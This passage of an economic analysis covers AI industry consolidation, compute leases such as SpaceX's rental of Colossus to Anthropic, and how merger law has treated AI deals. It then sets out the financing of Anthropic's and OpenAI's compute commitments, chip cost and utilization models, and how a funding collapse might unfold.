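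In all three cases the buyer paid mostly for people. That makes sense when a model loses its value within months. But it also means these deals tend to remove companies that might have reached the frontier later, a loss that doesn't show up in a count of current developers.

### Stakes held by suppliers

A cloud or chip company can invest in a developer that then spends much of the money on the investor's chips. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $5 billion to Anthropic as part of a deal for up to 5 gigawatts of compute, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI's 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership*. Such investments have so far helped maintain the number of independent developers, because Anthropic would have found it much harder to pay for its early models without them.

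The investor gains influence even without votes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and use that insight to compete with it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Moving software from one company's chips to another's also takes work. Anthropic has spent years building a system that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

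A supplier can also lose customers when one of their competitors buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for many developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google and OpenAI then cut back their work with Scale.

### Renting out the computers

In May 2026 Anthropic was limiting how much its customers could use Claude because it was short of chips, while SpaceX had chips it was struggling to use. Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the data centre had an ageing network and a mix of chip generations, and that SpaceX had trouble linking it to two other sites more than ten miles away. Slow connections hurt training badly but matter less for inference, because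 separate groups of chips can answer different customers.

Press reports often give the rent for Colossus 1 as $1.25 billion a month. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's June prospectus shows that this sum also paid for part of a newer site, Colossus II, and covered about 325,000 chips in all. Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded the deal.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
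|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if it runs to the end | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice to cancel | After three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The rent helps to explain why a developer might prefer to lease out its chips rather than use them. If the original $1.25 billion is divided evenly among the chips, Colossus 1 earned about $850 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion, so the rent would cover that in about 15 months, before electricity and other running costs. If a tenant will pay that much, a parent company that keeps the site for Grok has to believe that its own models are worth more than the rent it gives up.

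Google also agreed to lease about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to 董, in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，"算力租赁"ARR高达260亿美元*. That is about $8,400 per chip per month, more than twice the average in Anthropic's June deal. Newer chips could explain some of the difference.

Meta may also start renting out compute. On 1 July, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was building a business to sell excess capacity. Mark Zuckerberg confirmed about a week later that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). Meta could undercut companies that specialise in renting out compute, such as CoreWeave, partly because it bought many of its chips before memory prices rose. Matsuoka reports that shares in these specialist companies fell sharply after the Meta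 and SpaceX announcements.

Meta and xAI are still developing AI models, so Matsuoka's description of them as "former AI labs" was premature. SpaceX reported in its May prospectus that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it was selling Grok 4.5 in July. Meta is still developing its Muse models, and it planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026. It would have little reason to buy so many new chips if it had stopped competing, unless it planned to make its money by renting them out.

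Neither the lease nor the rental plan had therefore reduced the number of developers, but both make it easier for a company to stop training frontier models. Without tenants, a company that stopped would be left with very expensive idle chips, whereas SpaceX can now move a data centre from Grok to a paying rival. If a company rents out its newest data centre and releases no new large model for a year, that would be a sign that it has stopped.

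Parekh (2026), in *AI*, already describes the frontier as a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. This description fits independent developers' revenues but not model capability, since Google's models are close behind.

### New laboratories

While some companies are being absorbed, researchers keep leaving the large developers to found new ones. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round from investors including Alphabet, Google's parent (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). The company has 43 staff.

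Others have raised similar sums. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had a product. Reflection AI, started by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion that October.

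These sums are large for a start-up but small for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so Discovery Loop's whole round would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for less than three weeks. The round would not cover one frontier training run, which Matsuoka estimates at $1.5 billion. Including the experiments needed to develop it, such a model could cost $7.5 billion to $15 billion.

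Besides raising money, a new laboratory has to reserve chips in competition with companies that order years ahead, build the software to run thousands of them together, and collect the data and tests that established developers already have. It then needs customers to pay for the next model, and it must keep its staff. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

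xAI shows that a new company can get there quickly. But it had Musk's money and reputation behind it, and within three years of its founding it had merged into a richer company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the better example of a new laboratory that stayed independent, though it started when frontier models were far cheaper to train.

A small laboratory could still change the industry by finding a much cheaper way to train models. Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations", though he gives no figures. Such a company doesn't replace a developer that has dropped out until it releases a model close to the leaders'. Some of these companies also depend on the firms they might challenge. Reflection AI rents compute from SpaceX, and Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop gives Alphabet an early view of a company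 it might compete with or buy.

### How merger law treats these deals

Under merger law, a competition authority must decide first whether a deal falls within its powers, and then whether the deal would harm competition. Most AI deals have raised difficulties at the first step.

In the United States, companies must notify the government before a large purchase of voting shares or assets (the minimum was $133.9 million in 2026), and then usually wait 30 days. Hiring staff doesn't count as buying an asset. Taking a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Buying non-voting shares, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, doesn't require notification either. The authorities can still challenge a deal that companies didn't have to report, but they may learn of it only after the staff have moved.

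European Union merger rules apply to deals that bring a lasting change in control of a company, meaning the power to decide its commercial behaviour. The companies' sales must also exceed certain thresholds, which a young AI company may not reach. Britain's test is broader. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine a deal that gives the buyer only "material influence" over another company's policy, and it can treat a group of staff with their know-how as a business. The target's British sales or the companies' combined market share must still be large enough.

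An authority with the power to review a deal estimates how much the deal would concentrate the market. The 2023 US merger guidelines use an index that adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Under these guidelines, the US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% of sales. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 225, or 2,950. If the two smallest merge, their combined 30% contributes 900 instead of 450, and the index rises to 3,400. The authorities would therefore presume that even this merger is harmful.

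The merging companies could try the failing-firm defence, which allows a merger if the weaker company would otherwise leave the market. In the United States they would have to prove that the weaker company could not pay its debts in the near future, could not recover by reorganising in bankruptcy, and had looked for a less harmful buyer. An offer from such a buyer counts even if it is far below the rival's bid, as long as it exceeds what the assets would fetch in liquidation. An AI developer would find this hard to prove while cloud companies and investors still want its staff and chips. This would be easier after a general collapse in funding, and the authorities might then have to accept mergers they would normally block.

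A licence-and-hire deal avoids merger review, but companies also have other reasons to choose one. A full American investigation can take about a year, long enough for a model to become obsolete and researchers to leave. The buyer may also not want the target's product or its legal liabilities. The structure alone therefore doesn't prove that a company was trying to evade review.

### What the authorities found

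| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | Counted as a merger; cleared in September 2024 |
| German Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and Inflection | Counted as a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany (November 2024) |
| European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | Dropped in September 2024 |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market share were too small (September 2024) |
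| CMA | Google and Anthropic | Google had no material influence (November 2024) |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control (March 2025) |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had not gained lasting control (2024) |

The Inflection decisions matter most for later hiring deals. The CMA found that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business without buying shares, and cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor with few British users. A similar deal for a leading developer would be much harder to clear. The European Commission had planned to examine the deal at the request of seven member states, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that states could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

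American authorities have mostly gathered information. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make chips and staff harder for others to get, make switching suppliers costly, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The FTC reportedly examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI, both after the deals had taken effect. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. The FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency would look more closely at hiring deals.

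None of these inquiries examined a compute lease between rivals. A lease of a few years usually looks like an ordinary supply contract, even when it transfers more computing power than most mergers would.

### Depending on a rival's computers

From January 2027, SpaceX can give notice on the first of its agreements with Anthropic and take the chips back by early April. It can end the second agreement by the end of May. Much of the capacity meant to replace these chips will arrive later, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expects to spend about $46 billion on its longer-term commitments to other suppliers in the year to September 2027, so losing SpaceX would leave a very large gap in its computing capacity.

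SpaceX has reasons not to do this. Bloomberg has identified Anthropic as the customer that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers because chips were scarce. Anthropic is in the weaker position if that remains true, but it can threaten to leave and demand a lower price if chips become plentiful.

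A developer in Anthropic's position can protect itself by negotiating a longer notice period, spreading the end dates of its leases and making sure its models run on several kinds of chip. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres that partners will run for it, for about $125 billion over five years. These leases reduce its reliance on rivals but commit it to paying even if demand for Claude falls.

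Mergers between frontier developers would leave safety regulators with fewer companies to inspect, but each would be harder to discipline because shutting down its model would disrupt more of the economy. Hiring deals can separate a product from the people who understand it. Character.AI's app kept its users after the company's founders left for Google, and families who later sued over harm to teenagers named both companies as defendants.

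Regulators could check a developer's account of a training run against the records of the company leasing out the chips, which show how many the developer used and for how long. Competition authorities could close much of the gap in notification by also requiring companies to report large compute leases between competing developers and deals that move a large share of a rival's research staff.

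## How the build-out is paid for, and what must hold for it to pay

Anthropic rents most of its computing power from several suppliers, including SpaceX. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on its own property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies must first buy the chips and build the data centres for these leases, and they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

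The money to repay investors and lenders comes from customers. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Cloud companies and data-centre owners use that money to pay for electricity and staff and to recover what they spent on buildings and chips. Chip designers such as Nvidia in turn pay manufacturers and memory makers. Memory makes up 40 to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts, according to Matsuoka. Investors and lenders cover the costs of a data centre until it starts earning rent. If customers spend less than expected, the contracts determine who loses money.

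### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a company that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. In April 2026, for example, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. When Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on Amazon's compute, Amazon records revenue even though no outside customer has paid anything.

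The deal is only partly circular, because even the full $25 billion would cover no more than a quarter of the spending. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors. The bigger danger for Amazon is that, if Anthropic does badly, Amazon would lose money on both its Anthropic shares and the data centres it built for Anthropic.

Nvidia has taken a similar risk with OpenAI. Huxiu reports that it invested $30 billion in the company and guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data-centre project in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper because lenders can turn to Nvidia if the project can't pay. But Nvidia might have to repay them just when a large customer stops buying its chips.

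### Debt outside the developer's accounts

A developer can keep debt off its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, by having a separate company borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to the developer. That company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

The newsletter Augment Pulse described a deal of this kind for Anthropic in June 2026, before anyone had publicly confirmed that it had closed. The plan was to sell about $35.5 billion of notes, a form of tradable debt. Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips to Anthropic, would support the "residual value" behind the safer notes, meaning it would cover some of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. For example, if lenders were still owed $2 billion at that point and the chips sold for $1.2 billion, a full guarantee would cost Broadcom $800 million.

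The October prospectus lists about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom, according to Parekh. Under US accounting rules, a lease joins the tenant's balance sheet only when it starts. The $321.4 billion of leases that have not yet started therefore appears in the notes to the accounts, not in Anthropic's recorded debts. Some of the related electricity contracts last 20 years, so those sites will need to replace their chips and find paying users several times before the contracts end.

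### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss in the third. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before items such as interest. The figures below come from the October prospectus and its amended version, which Rijo (2026) covers in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

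| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. That charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

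Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year, about $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and agrees to repay it with 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, it owes shares worth $3 billion, and its accounts show a $2 billion loss although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in more cash than they used, compared with a net outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier.

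Selling Claude is very profitable before research costs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half went to serving customers. Anthropic could therefore cut its losses quickly in a bad year by doing less research, but only if its contracts let it give up the chips, and it would risk falling behind its rivals.

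### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports on the October prospectus gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments because they counted different contracts:

- Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion. This adds $417 billion of signed deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.
- The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gave about $637 billion. It probably counts cloud contracts and the Broadcom leases but not the other leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cloud contracts at $475 billion or more, and adding Broadcom's $161 billion gives $636 billion.
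- Mowshowitz and Parekh gave about $800 billion. Adding all $321.4 billion of future leases to the cloud contracts gives $796 billion, so this total appears to include both.

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November raised its total compute commitments to $895.4 billion, including deals signed after September. A further amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

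Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion in commitments. About $213.8 billion of that was in arrangements that had termination rights or depended on conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for compute deals without fixed dollar amounts.

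### OpenAI's need for cash

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, according to Huxiu. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, assuming revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at November's pace of about $50 billion a year and costs did not fall, OpenAI would need about $95 billion that year.

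Investors have become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, but had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November and extended the deadline.

Totals for OpenAI's compute commitments are even less certain than Anthropic's. Matsuoka cites a reported figure of about $1.15 trillion but warns that it mixes firm contracts with plans. The main deals around OpenAI vary widely in status:

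| Arrangement | Reported size | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate data-centre programme | $500 billion | Announced joint venture |
| Oracle cloud contract | $300 billion over five years | Reported contract, terms undisclosed |
| AMD chip deal | $90 billion | Announced agreement |
| Amazon cloud deal | $38 billion | Announced agreement |
| Nvidia investment in OpenAI | $100 billion | Letter of intent, stalled in February |

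Adding these amounts up would be misleading. The first two may overlap because Oracle is a partner in Stargate, and OpenAI would have received the last.

The Oracle contract matters most to lenders, because Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the capacity. Huxiu reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December as worries about OpenAI's finances grew. Oracle says it has all the funding it needs for the contract. Lenders also seem hesitant elsewhere. In August Nvidia and six Wall Street firms launched a $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure, but no money had been invested under it by 19 November.

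### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers fixed minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean lists the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google by July 2033, $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference. The suppliers must also provide the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

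Most of Anthropic's customers have not committed to future purchases. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 1% of what Anthropic now owes its suppliers. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

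Anthropic can meet these commitments only by growing, but it expects its growth to slow. In the second quarter it spent about half of its revenue on compute. To pay the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 at that ratio, it would need about $141 billion of revenue over the year, roughly double its third-quarter pace. Payments then average about $117 billion a year for three and a quarter years, which would require annual revenue of $234 billion at the same ratio.

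Ordering less compute is risky too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a shortage would send customers to competitors, while excessive commitments could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a revenue forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. Ordering too little in advance was expensive in the third quarter. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same $5 billion of compute for a third less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

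The stock-market listing gave Anthropic much more room for error. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes, but strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83, for about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A private share sale at the same time brought the total to nearly $120 billion, Huxiu reports. Anthropic already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together, these sums come to about $250 billion, which would cover more than half of its commitments to the end of 2030, though it must also pay salaries and other costs. OpenAI has no comparable reserve and does not expect to list its shares until 2027.

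### The cost of running old and new chips

Whether chip owners can recover their money depends on how busy the chips are and what each hour of use earns. Matsuoka built a model of this in July 2026. To generate each new token, a chip reads the AI model's active weights and a record of the earlier text from memory. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so Matsuoka measures output by the data a chip moves from memory, in petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

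1. The hourly cost of a new chip includes its purchase price. Matsuoka multiplies the price by 1.5 to include networking and the building, then spreads the total over four years, or 35,040 hours.
2. Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and the data centre draws 1.3 times as much power as the chip alone. Staff and maintenance add $0.25 an hour.
3. The data moved in an hour equals the memory's speed in terabytes per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times 3.6 to convert to petabytes per hour.
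4. Dividing the hourly cost by the data moved gives the cost per petabyte.

An Nvidia H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts and can read 3.35 terabytes a second, of which Matsuoka assumes it achieves half. If the owner has already paid off the chip, only running costs remain:

(0.7 × 1.3 × 0.08 + 0.25) / (3.35 × 0.5 × 3.6) = about $0.054 per petabyte

A newer GB300 bought for $55,000 in 2026 moves more than twice as much data, but its owner still has to recover the purchase price:

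(55,000 × 1.5 / 35,040 + 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.08 + 0.25) / (8 × 0.55 × 3.6) = about $0.174 per petabyte

The new system therefore costs 3.2 times as much per petabyte as the H100. About 86% of that cost is the purchase price, so once paid off, the new system would cost $0.025 per petabyte, less than half as much as the H100. Companies that bought chips a few years ago can undercut new entrants and still make a profit. Today's buyers will have the same advantage once they have paid off their chips, if they are still in business.

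Chip buyers need some high-paying customers to survive. Matsuoka assumes that ordinary models sell for 30% above the running cost of old chips, or about $0.07 per petabyte, and that the best models sell for $0.40. A GB300 then breaks even if about 31% of its output sells at the higher price, but Matsuoka considers 10 to 20% realistic. Chips bought in 2027 break even at only 8 to 11% because the next generation moves data more cheaply. If competition from cheap models also lowers the top price, buyers in 2028 and 2029 become the most at risk.

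### How much demand would fill the data centres

Matsuoka also tested whether there will be enough work for all the chips. Under the construction plans announced by mid-2026, capacity grows by 45%, 40% and 30% in the three years to 2029, or about 2.6 times in all. Better software meanwhile reduces the data moved per token by about 30% a year. If token use grows 1.5 times a year, demand for data movement grows by only 5%, because 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. After three years the chips are less than half used:

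(1.5 × 0.7)³ / 2.6 = about 45%

If token use doubles every year, the same calculation gives about 106%, so demand roughly fills the available capacity. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves:

| Yearly growth in token use | Chips in use in 2029, if data per token falls 15% a year | 30% a year | 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80% | 45% | 22% |
| 2 times | 189% | 106% | 51% |
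| 2.5 times | 369% | 206% | 100% |

Figures above 100% mean a shortage. Matsuoka treats 90% utilization as the point at which the build-out pays. If efficiency improves at the middle rate, token use must grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year to reach that point. Slower efficiency gains would help chip owners, and Matsuoka thinks a slowdown is plausible because one of the main techniques, compressing the record of earlier text, is close to its theoretical limit.

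Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The four-year chip life matters a great deal. With the other figures unchanged, a GB300 costs about $0.22 per petabyte if it lasts three years and $0.12 if it lasts six. Memory prices matter almost as much for later buyers. Matsuoka's prices for a 2028 chip imply about $0.08 per petabyte if memory becomes cheaper and $0.11 if the shortage continues. An owner still paying off a 2026 chip at $0.174 would find it hard to compete with either.

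The test also assumes the capacity planned as of July, but companies have signed new contracts since. If capacity grew fourfold instead of 2.6 times, a yearly doubling of token use would fill only 69% of it. On the other hand, the test links demand to tokens, while most of Anthropic's compute bill is for research. Research can use chips when customer demand falls short, but someone still has to pay for it.

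Token counts are a poor measure of what people will pay for. Google's count rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, to 3.2 quadrillion a month, but it includes AI summaries that Google adds to search results without users requesting them. Other counts include tokens sold below cost and tokens that agents use to reread the same text. Matsuoka estimates that, after adjusting for these, demand was growing two- to threefold a year, compared with four- to sevenfold in the raw counts. The low end of that estimate is only slightly above the 1.9 threshold. Matsuoka therefore recommends tracking dollars as well as tokens, and puts the chance of a crash by 2030 at 25%.

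Later data are mixed. OpenRouter's weekly token count was about 31 trillion in late May and had risen almost sixfold by November. But in its latest four weeks of data, token use kept growing while spending did not. Matsuoka treats that combination as a sign of a crash if it lasts for two consecutive quarters. Four weeks of data from one small platform are far too little to show this, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in October. OpenAI's flat revenue is more worrying because its business is much larger than OpenRouter's.

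### How long the shortage lasts

The optimists' best argument is that demand has so far exceeded supply, so both old and new chips have earned good money. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter because it could not get enough under long contracts. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents was behind schedule, Sean reports.

Rents also show how profitable chips have been. The June terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX work out at roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. In Matsuoka's model, a paid-off H100 costs $0.32 an hour to run and a new GB300 costs $2.75 an hour, including its purchase price. At $5.30 an hour, the GB300 would pay for itself in about two years. The comparison is rough because SpaceX's data centres contain several generations of chips, but rents could fall a lot before most owners lost money.

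Rents would have to stay high for those two years, and contracts don't always guarantee that. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, for example, could end within months. New memory factories should also start to ease the chip shortage in 2027 and 2028, although the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. High rents also lead developers to order capacity years ahead. Much of what they are ordering now will arrive after 2028, and nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce then.

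## How a collapse would unfold, and what would survive it

If chips become plentiful before developers have finished paying for them, some developers will fail. People use "collapse" to mean a fall in share prices, companies failing to pay what they owe, or models that stop improving. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

South Korea's main share index fell 44% in 40 days during June and July 2026. Two memory makers made up more than half of the index. Yet in October, AI companies still wanted more computing power than they could rent.

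A company can also run short of money while its sales grow quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, increased its revenue by 168% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026).

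If models stopped improving, developers might make more money at first, because they could cut research spending. But rivals would catch up within months and prices would fall towards running costs. In one scenario from *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, a giant training run brings only modest gains in 2027, AI shares plunge, and only the biggest companies are well placed to survive. METR's measurements show no such stall so far.

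### The falls of autumn 2026

American shares, led by AI companies, reached a record on 6 October and then had three especially bad days, on 5 November (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), 20 November (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026) and 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

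| Date | S&P 500 (large companies) | Nasdaq Composite (more technology) | Reasons given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | Midterm voters backed limits on data centres |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | Borrowing costs, slower data-centre construction, resignation of Nvidia's chief executive |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | OpenAI's flat revenue, senators' questioning of Nvidia's chief executive |

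Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November alone, and the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its record. The index fell again on 4 December but still closed 5.5% higher than on 20 November.

A fall of this size is weak evidence about whether companies will fail. *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (Veiga, 2026) reports that since 1946 the S&P 500 has recovered from 25 such falls before they reached 20%, while 14 others fell at least that far. Some of the causes of the autumn fall had nothing to do with anyone's ability to pay. Jensen Huang left Nvidia after reports about personal conduct, and the company reinstated him eleven days later. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the week of the worst falls.

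Borrowing costs are a better warning. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX had to offer 8.3% interest on $32 billion of new debt, or about $2.7 billion a year. SpaceX can pay that out of its rocket and satellite businesses, but a company that only rents out chips would have to pay a higher rate, if it could borrow at all.

### From a missed target to a forced sale

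Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips to serve one developer. It borrows $9 billion of the price at 8% interest and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years, or about $2.25 billion a year. The developer pays $3 billion a year in rent and the site costs $400 million to run. That leaves $2.6 billion, enough to pay the lender. A failure might then go like this:

1. The developer's revenue comes in 20% below plan. Investors offer it less money at a lower valuation, as they did with OpenAI this autumn.
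2. The developer cancels the orders it can and demands a 20% rent cut on the rest. The cloud company now has $2 billion a year left after running costs, $250 million less than it owes.
3. Other developers give up chips too, so rents and resale prices fall. If the chips lose 45% of their value in the first year, they are worth $5.5 billion, while the cloud company still owes about $7.5 billion.
4. The cloud company breaches the terms of its loan. Depending on those terms, the lenders can hold back the site's cash, demand early repayment or seize the chips.
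5. The lenders sell the chips. This lowers prices further and weakens the security behind other companies' loans. Buyers choose cheap used chips over new ones, so Nvidia and the memory makers lose orders.

Companies look for ways out of contracts long before they default. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a large data centre in New Mexico a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contract. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) attributes the notice to delays in securing electricity. According to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the site missed its planned 2028 opening, and said it was not leaving the project. Although a power delay isn't evidence of weak demand, a tenant that no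 longer needed a building could use one in the same way.

CoreWeave's loan agreements show where the losses would fall. Each loan depends on particular customers' contracts, and the cash from a deal repays that deal's loan first, so one customer's default is less likely to bring down the other loans. Lenders already treat customers differently. Under one agreement, they advance 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*).

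The parent company has less protection. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62% of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the separate deals. Almost $11 billion is due that year, so the parent would have to find very roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. It expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, under contracts customers have already signed. After that, it would need new contracts to keep such money coming in, and customers would probably sign fewer in a downturn.

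### Who is hit first

Young cloud companies with large debts and no other business would probably fail first. Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) argues that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay them without relying on the price of compute. Elon Musk has predicted that most of the 200 or so small cloud companies will fail or merge, though he has a stake in the outcome because SpaceX competes with them and could buy their sites cheaply. Nvidia would suffer next, because it has financed some of its own customers. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes heavy borrowing as one of the sector's main risks.

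Among the developers, new laboratories have the least money and OpenAI has the largest known losses. But OpenAI may have more time than its trouble raising money suggests, because a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that is all cash, it would last almost three years at the $45 billion OpenAI expects to use in 2026, but only about 16 months if revenue stayed flat while costs grew as planned.

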